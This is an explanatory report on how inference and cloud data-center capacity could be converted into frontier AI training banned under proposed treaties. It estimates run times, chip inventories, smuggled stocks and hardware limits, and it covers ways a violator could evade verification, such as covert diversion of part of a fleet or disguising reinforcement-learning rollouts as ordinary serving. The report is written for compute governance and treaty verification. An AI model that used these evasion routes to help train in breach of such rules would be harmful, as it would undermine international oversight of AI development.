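# Converting civilian inference and cloud capacity into prohibited frontier AI training

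## What it means to convert serving capacity to training

AI data centers do two kinds of work. Training produces a model by using chips to process a very large body of data and adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its output is good. Serving, which engineers also call inference, runs the finished model to answer requests. Some proposals for controlling AI would ban training beyond a certain size but leave serving alone, so that people could keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty article by article. A firm under this kind of ban would keep its data centers running for customers, so the ban would need a way to stop the firm from training on them.

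Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of a 2024 report on verifying AI agreements. MIRI argues for an international halt and employs Scher and his co-authors. If a state says it uses its chips only for inference, others therefore have to check. How much of a serving fleet a violator could use for training depends on what training requires of the memory, cables and power supply around the chips. Those requirements follow from what happens in a single training step.

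### A training step beside a serving step

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text, often millions of tokens, through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and passes on the result. The model then gives a probability for every possible next token, and a score called the loss measures how far these predictions were from the real text. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Different groups of chips process different parts of the batch and get different gradients, so they exchange these and average them. An optimizer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and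 the next step begins.

Serving uses only the forward pass. The chips process a customer's prompt, store intermediate results in a cache, and generate the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each token. The weights do not change, and copies of the model serving different customers never need to exchange data.

The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because each layer needs a gradient for its inputs as well as its weights. For a model with N weights and D tokens of text, training therefore takes about 6ND operations and serving about 2ND. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the same 6ND rule and gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1-405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, which implies about 15.6 trillion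 tokens of training text.

Training a model takes much more memory than serving it. In a common set-up (the Adam optimizer, with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers), training needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Serving needs one or two bytes per weight. For a model of Llama's size, that is about 6.5 terabytes for training and 0.4 to 0.8 for serving. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training stores between its two passes and the caches that serving keeps for each customer. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so six of them could just hold the weights for serving in 8-bit form, while the training state would fill 81. A trainer can spread that state over more chips, but the chips must then exchange more data.

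Training also generates far more network traffic than serving. At every training step, each copy of the model must send and receive gradients about as large as the model itself, here hundreds of gigabytes, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes of text. Serving a big model does require fast links among the chips that share one copy of it. These chips usually sit in a scale-up domain, a group of chips, often one rack, connected by short, very fast links so that they work almost as one. Training also uses the scale-out network, the slower network that joins racks and servers into one cluster. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs so much more bandwidth than serving that low-bandwidth cables would in effect confine chips to serving. The obvious workaround is low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange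 updates rarely.

Training and serving also draw electricity in different patterns. Chips in a training run work in lockstep, so their draw rises together during the passes and can fall together seconds later during an exchange. Averaged over an hour, though, it stays high and flat, day and night, for weeks. Serving draw follows customer demand through the day, and the small fluctuations from separate requests largely cancel out. An operator who knows this can install more equipment than the supply could feed if all of it ran at full draw at once, a practice called power oversubscription. A training run on the same machines would reduce the margin this relies on. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, sets power draw at 40% for serving and 80% for training. Both figures are model inputs, and a real data hall could differ greatly from either. The quantity to compare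 is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws, excluding cooling and other overhead.

Serving and training differ in which delays they can tolerate. Customers notice a pause of a second or two, so serving has to respond quickly. But its requests are independent, so a chip that fails interrupts only the few requests it was handling. A training cluster can be far from any user because nobody outside is waiting for each step. Inside the cluster, though, every chip waits for the slowest one, and a failure can send the whole run back to its last saved copy.

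All this best describes pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Rahman calls it the phase with the heaviest communication. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt, or rollout, is the same kind of computation as serving. A serving cluster can therefore produce rollouts with little change, provided that it periodically receives updated weights and that other chips do the backward passes. A firm that serves a frontier model also already has the model's weights on its chips, and could train it further without any new pre-training.

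### From chips to days

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Dividing it by the speed of the hardware gives the run time:

$$\text{run time} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Here, a chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Scher and colleagues instead use 16-bit speed, which peaks at 990 trillion on the H100. The two definitions agree only for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

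Scher and colleagues work one case through. Sixteen H100s, computing in 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They call these settings "realistic but optimistic". The same settings give the following times for larger clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
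| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Training in 16-bit numbers would double every entry. The bigger assumption is that 100,000 chips wired for serving could sustain 50% utilization on a single training job. If the network limits them to 5%, training would take about four months instead of 12 days.

### What "prohibited" could mean

No ban on frontier training appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The one concrete term that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described concerns military operations, not training (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). "Prohibited" therefore has to refer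 to proposed rules, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is useful because it gives exact numbers. The table shows them beside three legal thresholds that Rahman lists.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Draft agreement | Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Draft agreement | Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
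| Draft agreement | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring in a declared facility |
| US Executive Order 14110 (ended January 2025) | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the government |
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
| California SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports |

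None of the three laws forbids a training run of any size. Newer state laws don't either. Tam's *United States*, a review for the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits in Illinois from 2028. An American export rule does set a capacity threshold. Since 19 November 2026, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know that it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China and certain other countries. An H100 counts for 15,840 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents. The rule limits who may use the machines but doesn't limit the size of the models they may train.

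The draft's ban starts below the scale of frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. Breaking the rule can therefore take far less computation than building a frontier model. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could reach the threshold in a little over a day, but at the same settings they would need about eleven weeks to match the estimate for GPT-5.

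A serving firm could reach the limit on post-training even sooner. The draft counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, and bans it above 10²³ FLOP. 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass that limit in under three hours if they could sustain 50% utilization. The definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't settle whether rollouts count toward the total. This matters a great deal because rollouts can make up much of the computation and look like ordinary serving.

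Other proposals set limits based on what a model can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and would pause "advanced" development until a new regulator exists. The regulator would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold over time, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but has not proposed what the thresholds should be.

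Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that the US Treasury wants to drop the compute thresholds from its rules on foreign investment, arguing that no single measure can now identify advanced models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than compute. But no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, while anyone can estimate FLOP in advance from the number of chips and days. For the narrower question of what a serving fleet could be used to train, FLOP is the only one of these measures that allows a calculation.

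### Open or secret, and how fast

A party to an agreement could break it openly or secretly. In overt conversion, it switches capacity to training openly, perhaps after announcing that it has withdrawn. It can then cut off its customers and use every chip it controls, so its progress is limited by how soon others respond. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. For those, they rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting the project.

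Covert diversion takes part of the capacity while services appear normal, so it is limited to the share of the fleet that can go missing without customers or inspectors noticing. If a firm with 100,000 H100-equivalents diverted 5% of them, at the settings above it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days and 10²⁶ in nearly eight months. Compared with using the whole fleet, this would delay the smaller run by days and the larger one by months.

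Who is cheating also matters. A firm faces a domestic regulator, customers with contracts, and employees who may talk. MIRI expects domestic companies to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. A state can order several firms to pool their fleets, and it has power over the grid operator and the official records. But it may not own the machines or employ the people who know how to run a large training job on them.

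The speed of conversion can be measured as changeover time or breakout time. Changeover time runs from the order to reassign serving hardware until the training run is under way. Breakout time, a term borrowed from nuclear policy, runs from the decision to break an agreement until the prohibited model is trained. It includes any preparation, the changeover, the training run and any repeats after failures. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time to build a superintelligence, and they accept that leaving chips in service shortens it, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states scrapped the existing chips and the supply chain behind them.

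The size of the run determines whether changeover or training takes up more of the breakout time. On 100,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes less than three hours, and a run of 10²⁶ takes 12 days. If the changeover took one week, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and there were no other delays, it would account for almost all of the breakout time for the smaller run and a little over a third for the larger one.

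## Inventories of serving compute and who controls it

How fast a violator could finish a prohibited training run depends on how many chips it can use. No public register lists the world's AI chips, and the most detailed public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch counts chips by sale, by owner and by user. If Amazon buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the chip counts as one sale and is listed under Amazon by owner and under Anthropic by user. The user usually decides whether a chip serves customers or trains a model, so the user count shows how many chips a firm could convert to training on its own. The owner count matters when someone other than the user wants to take over the chip.

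### How the estimates work

The sales count is based mainly on the revenue that chip vendors report when they deliver hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s (the H200 is a version with more memory) in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000. Both figures come from a Monte Carlo model, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median of these totals, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. There is no revenue model for Huawei's chips, and a note in the data describes their ranges as "relatively unprincipled".

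Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many of the chips sold each company owns, using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, even if one AI developer uses every chip in the building.

The user count is more indirect, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the estimate for OpenAI, which starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The model assigns a 90% probability to this figure being IT power and a 10% probability to it being the draw of the whole site. It assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, and divides the power by the draw of each kind of chip, including its share of the server and network (about 1,450 watts for an H100). The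 median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices. That gave 1.64 million, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods share few inputs, so a very large error in the OpenAI figure is unlikely.

### The world stock and its owners

Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some weren't running yet, because chips can spend weeks or months after sale in a server factory, in storage or in an unfinished data hall. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were in operation, and if it is six months, about 12 million.

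Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of recent findings, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google. That is a tenth of everything vendors had sold by the end of 2025. If the whole stock grows 2.6-fold over 2026, it will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This total is an extrapolation, and the owner and user figures are for the end of 2025.

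By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at that date, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, with almost four million of those from its own TPUs. Rules binding these five companies would therefore cover most of the world's recorded chips.

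Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the stock of computing power, not counting smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Using customs records, which help to show where chips end up, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the two figures for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise China's share of the stock to between 8% and 9%. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

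### What developers use their chips for

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five large American developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
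| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

These figures vary in reliability. Those for OpenAI and SpaceXAI rest largely on the companies' own disclosures. The Anthropic figure starts from an estimate that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors in a memo. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of the parent company's fleet goes to the AI lab rather than to recommending posts, choosing advertisements and, at Google, serving cloud customers. It calls its guess for Meta "pretty rough".

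The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or under two-fifths of the 16 million chips that were probably running. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and companies that serve open models used much of the rest. A state could take many chips from businesses that don't run a frontier model without disrupting the best-known AI services.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and R&D, according to Epoch AI, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. That puts each half at nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

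Only a small part of research compute goes to the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of training the released models of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the research budgets in their stock-market filings. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they accounted for 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

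These shares are uncertain. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one group of video models whose training cost is hard to estimate. Without them, the figure falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also measured shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about 7% of its reported cloud bill for that year. A firm that already knew exactly what to train could therefore produce a new model with a small share of its fleet, which makes covert diversion more plausible. It would need far more if it still had to find out what works. Denain and Wu expect followers to need fewer experiments because they can copy leaders' findings, but their three cases are inconclusive because MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not.

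A ban on training would also change the inventory. Firms would probably move much of their research hardware to serving, since it would otherwise sit idle. The serving fleet could then include clusters built for training, which would be the easiest to convert back.

Both spending and serving capacity kept growing fast in 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, capacity for "agentic inference", or serving models that work through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. An inspector who assumed that training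 capacity had grown as fast as agentic inference capacity would therefore overestimate it, at least in FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, a firm that secretly diverted a large share of its chips to training would have to turn customers away, unless it could train using only chips that sit idle when demand is low.

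### Two examples of run time

The first example is a single site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which isn't especially large for 2026. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, has about 280,000. The second example is half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, assuming one job could use all of it. In both examples, each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and runs at 35% utilization, so it completes about 346 trillion useful operations a second.

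| Training run | 100,000-chip site | Half of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 hours | 55 minutes |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 days | 4 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 167 days | 19 days |

The smallest run matches the ban threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The largest is about the size of the training run for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, the largest known run according to Epoch AI. Training at the 100,000-chip site takes nearly three times as long as in the earlier table because that table assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization.

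All of these times are lower bounds for the hardware and number format in the example, because they leave out the changeover, failures, and any time chips spend waiting for data from one another beyond what the 35% allows for. The 35% is itself at the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. At 15%, the bottom of their range, the 10²⁶ run would take 78 days at the single site and 9 days on half of OpenAI's fleet. Uncertainty about the fleet's size matters less. Across the 90% interval, the same run at 35% takes 3 to 5.5 days on half the fleet.

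The second example is also less realistic. OpenAI's chips span several generations and sit in data centers run by several cloud companies, so combining half of them to run one job would be a major project in itself.

Frontier models may now need much more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Epoch AI warns that data on closed models are limited from early 2025 onward. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. One more year of that growth after Grok 4 would give a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take more than two years at the 100,000-chip site and 96 days on half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's fleet to more than triple during 2026, which would cut the 96 days to about a month.

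### Who could order a conversion

Three parties can share control of a rented chip. The owner holds title to it. The tenant pays to use it and chooses what runs on it. The operator keeps the machines, network and power running, and can physically switch them off. A cloud company is often both owner and operator, but some arrangements are more complicated. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. Outside investors also own part of some data centers.

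A company that rents its compute is in the best position to convert it quickly from serving to training. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, but they direct most of the work on it. Both use their rented fleets for research as well as serving, so moving chips from one to the other is an ordinary management decision. Under a ban, a cloud provider that knew about a forbidden run would have a strong legal reason to cut the customer off. But the provider might not know, because a customer who reserves a whole cluster doesn't normally have to explain each job.

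Developers have less control over chips that a cloud company uses to sell their models under its own brand. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, and OpenAI may be unable to reassign that hardware to research, according to Epoch AI. The fleet Microsoft uses for this may be as much as 25% of the size of OpenAI's own. For Anthropic, the comparable share was roughly 10% of its total compute in 2025. A developer would need the cloud company's cooperation to convert these chips to training. The cloud company could reassign them itself but might lack the skills or permission to train the developer's model further.

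Google and Meta own most of the chips that their AI labs use, so a conversion there could begin with an order from the chief executive. Its scale would depend on who else uses the company's chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses 46% of the company's running chips, with an interval of 32% to 67%. To convert most of the remaining chips, Google would have to take some computing away from search and advertising or break its promises to cloud customers.

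SpaceX would face the same problem more acutely. Since May 2026 it has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of the neighboring Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. SpaceX owns these machines, but its own AI lab can't train on them while the contracts run.

An owner who took back rented chips would break the contract, lose the rent and probably face a lawsuit. The rent can be large. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years and Amazon's cloud division $100 billion over ten, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). But none of this physically prevents the owner from locking the tenant out, and a court might award damages only months later, after a training run of a few weeks had ended. Public reports of these deals mostly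 give prices and durations, so it's unclear whether any of them let the owner reclaim the chips on a government's order.

A state could try to override the contracts. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other customers. Courts would have to decide whether that power justifies clearing commercial services off a large fleet, but a government in a hurry might act before they ruled. The government would still depend on the operators' staff and a developer's engineers.

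A state's control over chips also depends on where they are. American cloud companies often build abroad, where the host government can stop a conversion by seizing the site or cutting its power. Chinese companies also rent chips outside China. Beijing could order a Chinese tenant to start a forbidden run on them, but the foreign owner or host government could end it by closing the account. A long training run would face that risk for weeks. Chips on a state's own territory, owned and operated by its own companies, are therefore more useful to a violator than the same number of rented chips abroad.

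### What the inventories leave out

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites that Epoch tracks using satellite images and building permits. Sales records show that the other 56% exists, but not which data centers hold it. Inspectors could start from the owners' accounts, but they would have to find out for themselves whether a company's 100,000 chips are in one place.

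The counts also include almost no information about how the chips are networked. An inventory would show the same number for 100,000 H100-equivalents in a single cluster with a fast network as for 12,500 eight-chip servers spread across dozens of cities. Some of the chips may be well suited to inference but poorly suited to training. In these figures, "use" means that a developer has the chips available, whether or not they are busy.

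Owners' records also omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as leaving legitimate supply chains, and scales this up by assuming that between 10% and 80% of such cases come to light. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one sells. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is largely a guess, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the width of that interval deserves more attention than the central estimate.

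Separate evidence suggests that the problem is large. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Trade statistics show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Neither gap proves where the missing machines went.

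A single training job using all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in five days at the settings above. Many of the chips are probably too scattered for that, since one dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. But some channels may be much bigger. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. If most of the rest also arrived and went to a single buyer, that buyer could have a cluster about the size of the 100,000-chip site, and no public inventory would list it.

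## Chip specifications and the ability to train

H100-equivalents measure a chip's arithmetic speed, but training also depends on its memory, numerical precision, links to other chips and software.

### What training demands of a chip

Arithmetic itself is rarely the obstacle. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$ to produce $y = Wx$. In the backward pass, the chip starts from $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, and computes two products:

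$$W^{T}\delta \quad \text{and} \quad \delta x^{T}$$

For each layer, training computes a gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs, and a gradient for the weights. Both are computed by matrix multiplication, which serving also relies on, so training needs no special circuit that a chipmaker could leave out.

Memory separates the two jobs more sharply. For every weight $w$, the Adam optimizer keeps one running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

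$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each change, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages move, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full algorithm also corrects the averages early in training. The chips must keep $m$ and $v$ because the next step uses them. At four bytes each, they take up half of the 16 bytes per weight in the set-up described earlier. Serving needs only one byte per weight in 8-bit form, or half a byte in 4-bit form.

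A model with one trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes of memory for training and 1 or 0.5 terabytes for serving. The table divides these totals by the memory of each of four chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the figures for Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i, and NVIDIA gives the figure for the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for very fast serving.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for training | Chips for 8-bit serving | Chips for 4-bit serving |
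|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 200 | 13 | 7 |
| TPU 8t | 216 GB | 75 | 5 | 3 |
| TPU 8i | 288 GB | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB (on-chip) | 32,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A trainer could reduce the figures in the first column somewhat. For example, storing the two running averages in 8-bit form would cut 16 bytes to 10, and 125 H100s would be enough. But the chips must also hold intermediate results between the forward and backward passes. If a model has 60 layers and each receives 7,000 16-bit numbers per token, saving only those inputs takes 0.84 megabytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. The chips must then recompute everything else during the backward pass.

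Even 200 H100s is far fewer than the thousand or more that would be needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within two weeks, so memory doesn't stop a large fleet of ordinary AI chips from training. The handful of chips that serve one copy of a model don't have enough memory to train it alone, so a violator has to combine the chips that serve many copies.

Training also needs higher numerical precision than serving. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding erases any update smaller than about 0.2% of a weight. Thousands of small updates could be lost this way, so trainers keep a 32-bit copy of each weight. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* notes that they still need this copy when a chip does most of its multiplication in 4-bit numbers. But if a chip lacked 32-bit arithmetic, the CPUs beside it could run the optimizer, because the optimizer does relatively little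 computation. It does perhaps 20 operations per weight at each step, while the forward and backward passes do about six per weight for each of the batch's millions of tokens.

The links between chips matter because the chips have to add up their gradients during training. In one common method, the chips form a ring and divide the gradients into as many pieces as there are chips. Each chip sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After one trip around the ring every sum is complete, and a second trip gives all the chips a copy. Each chip sends about twice the total size of the gradients, however many chips are in the ring, so neighbors need high-capacity links.

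Serving a large model depends more on short paths between any two chips. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many blocks of weights. Those blocks may sit on distant chips, and every extra hop delays the answer.

Software is the easiest of these requirements to change. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX work out the backward pass automatically, but each kind of chip needs a compiler that turns the result into efficient code, as well as programs that exchange gradients and save the state of the run. If a vendor provides software only for inference, a violator would have to write the rest, which could take a skilled team a long time but requires no new hardware.

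### General GPUs and Google's split product line

Nvidia sells its GPUs for both training and inference, and describes Rubin, its 2026 generation, as a general-purpose chip for the two. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* gives Rubin's 4-bit speed for inference as 50 quadrillion operations a second, and an earlier Tom's Hardware article gives 35 quadrillion for training. A Rubin fleet would therefore lose 30% of its peak speed by switching from inference to training. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 56 of them could hold the training state of the trillion-weight model.

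Google has gone further toward specialization. In April 2026 it announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving, which Gupta and Mugazambi compare:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Large-scale pre-training | Serving and reasoning |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Main memory speed | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak 4-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
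| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | 1,152 (up to 1,024 active) |

The differences follow from how the two jobs use memory. To generate one token for one customer, a serving chip reads each weight it needs and does only two operations with it, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. A training chip uses each weight it loads for thousands of tokens. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's engineers said that inference needs more memory for a given amount of arithmetic. As a result, Google's serving chip has more room for training state than its training chip, with a peak speed only 20% lower.

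The 8i's network is less favorable to training. The 8t uses a torus, a three-dimensional grid in which every line of chips closes into a ring, which suits the exchange of gradients. The 8i's network, Boardfly, joins eight four-chip boards into a group and connects up to 36 groups through optical switches. Data needs at most seven hops between any two of 1,024 chips in Boardfly, compared with 16 in a torus. Boardfly may handle gradient exchange less efficiently, but it has plenty of capacity. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports the same total link speed for both chips, 19.2 terabits a second. The 8i also lacks the 8t's SparseCores, circuits that StorageReview considers useful for routing tokens when training mixture-of-experts models.

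Software wouldn't delay a violator for long. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips "can run various workloads" and support JAX, PyTorch and MaxText. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that MaxText is a ready-made program for pre-training language models.

Pod size is a clearer limit on training. The 1,024 active chips in an 8i pod have 295 terabytes of memory, enough for 18 copies of the trillion-weight training state. If they ran 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of their 4-bit speed, they would reach the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days at 35% utilization, or 45 days at 10%. At 35% utilization, they would reach the draft's lower limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP, in 31 hours. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one pod three and a half years at that rate, so a violator would have to combine many pods over slower links.

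An inspector could also misjudge the computing power of these chips, because published sources label the same speed differently. heise online gives the peak speed of an 8i pod as 11.6 quintillion 8-bit operations a second, but multiplying Google's per-chip 4-bit figure by 1,152 chips gives the same total. One TPU 8i is worth about 2.6 H100-equivalents if Google's label is right and 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed, or 5.1 if heise online's label is right.

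### Chips built around on-chip memory

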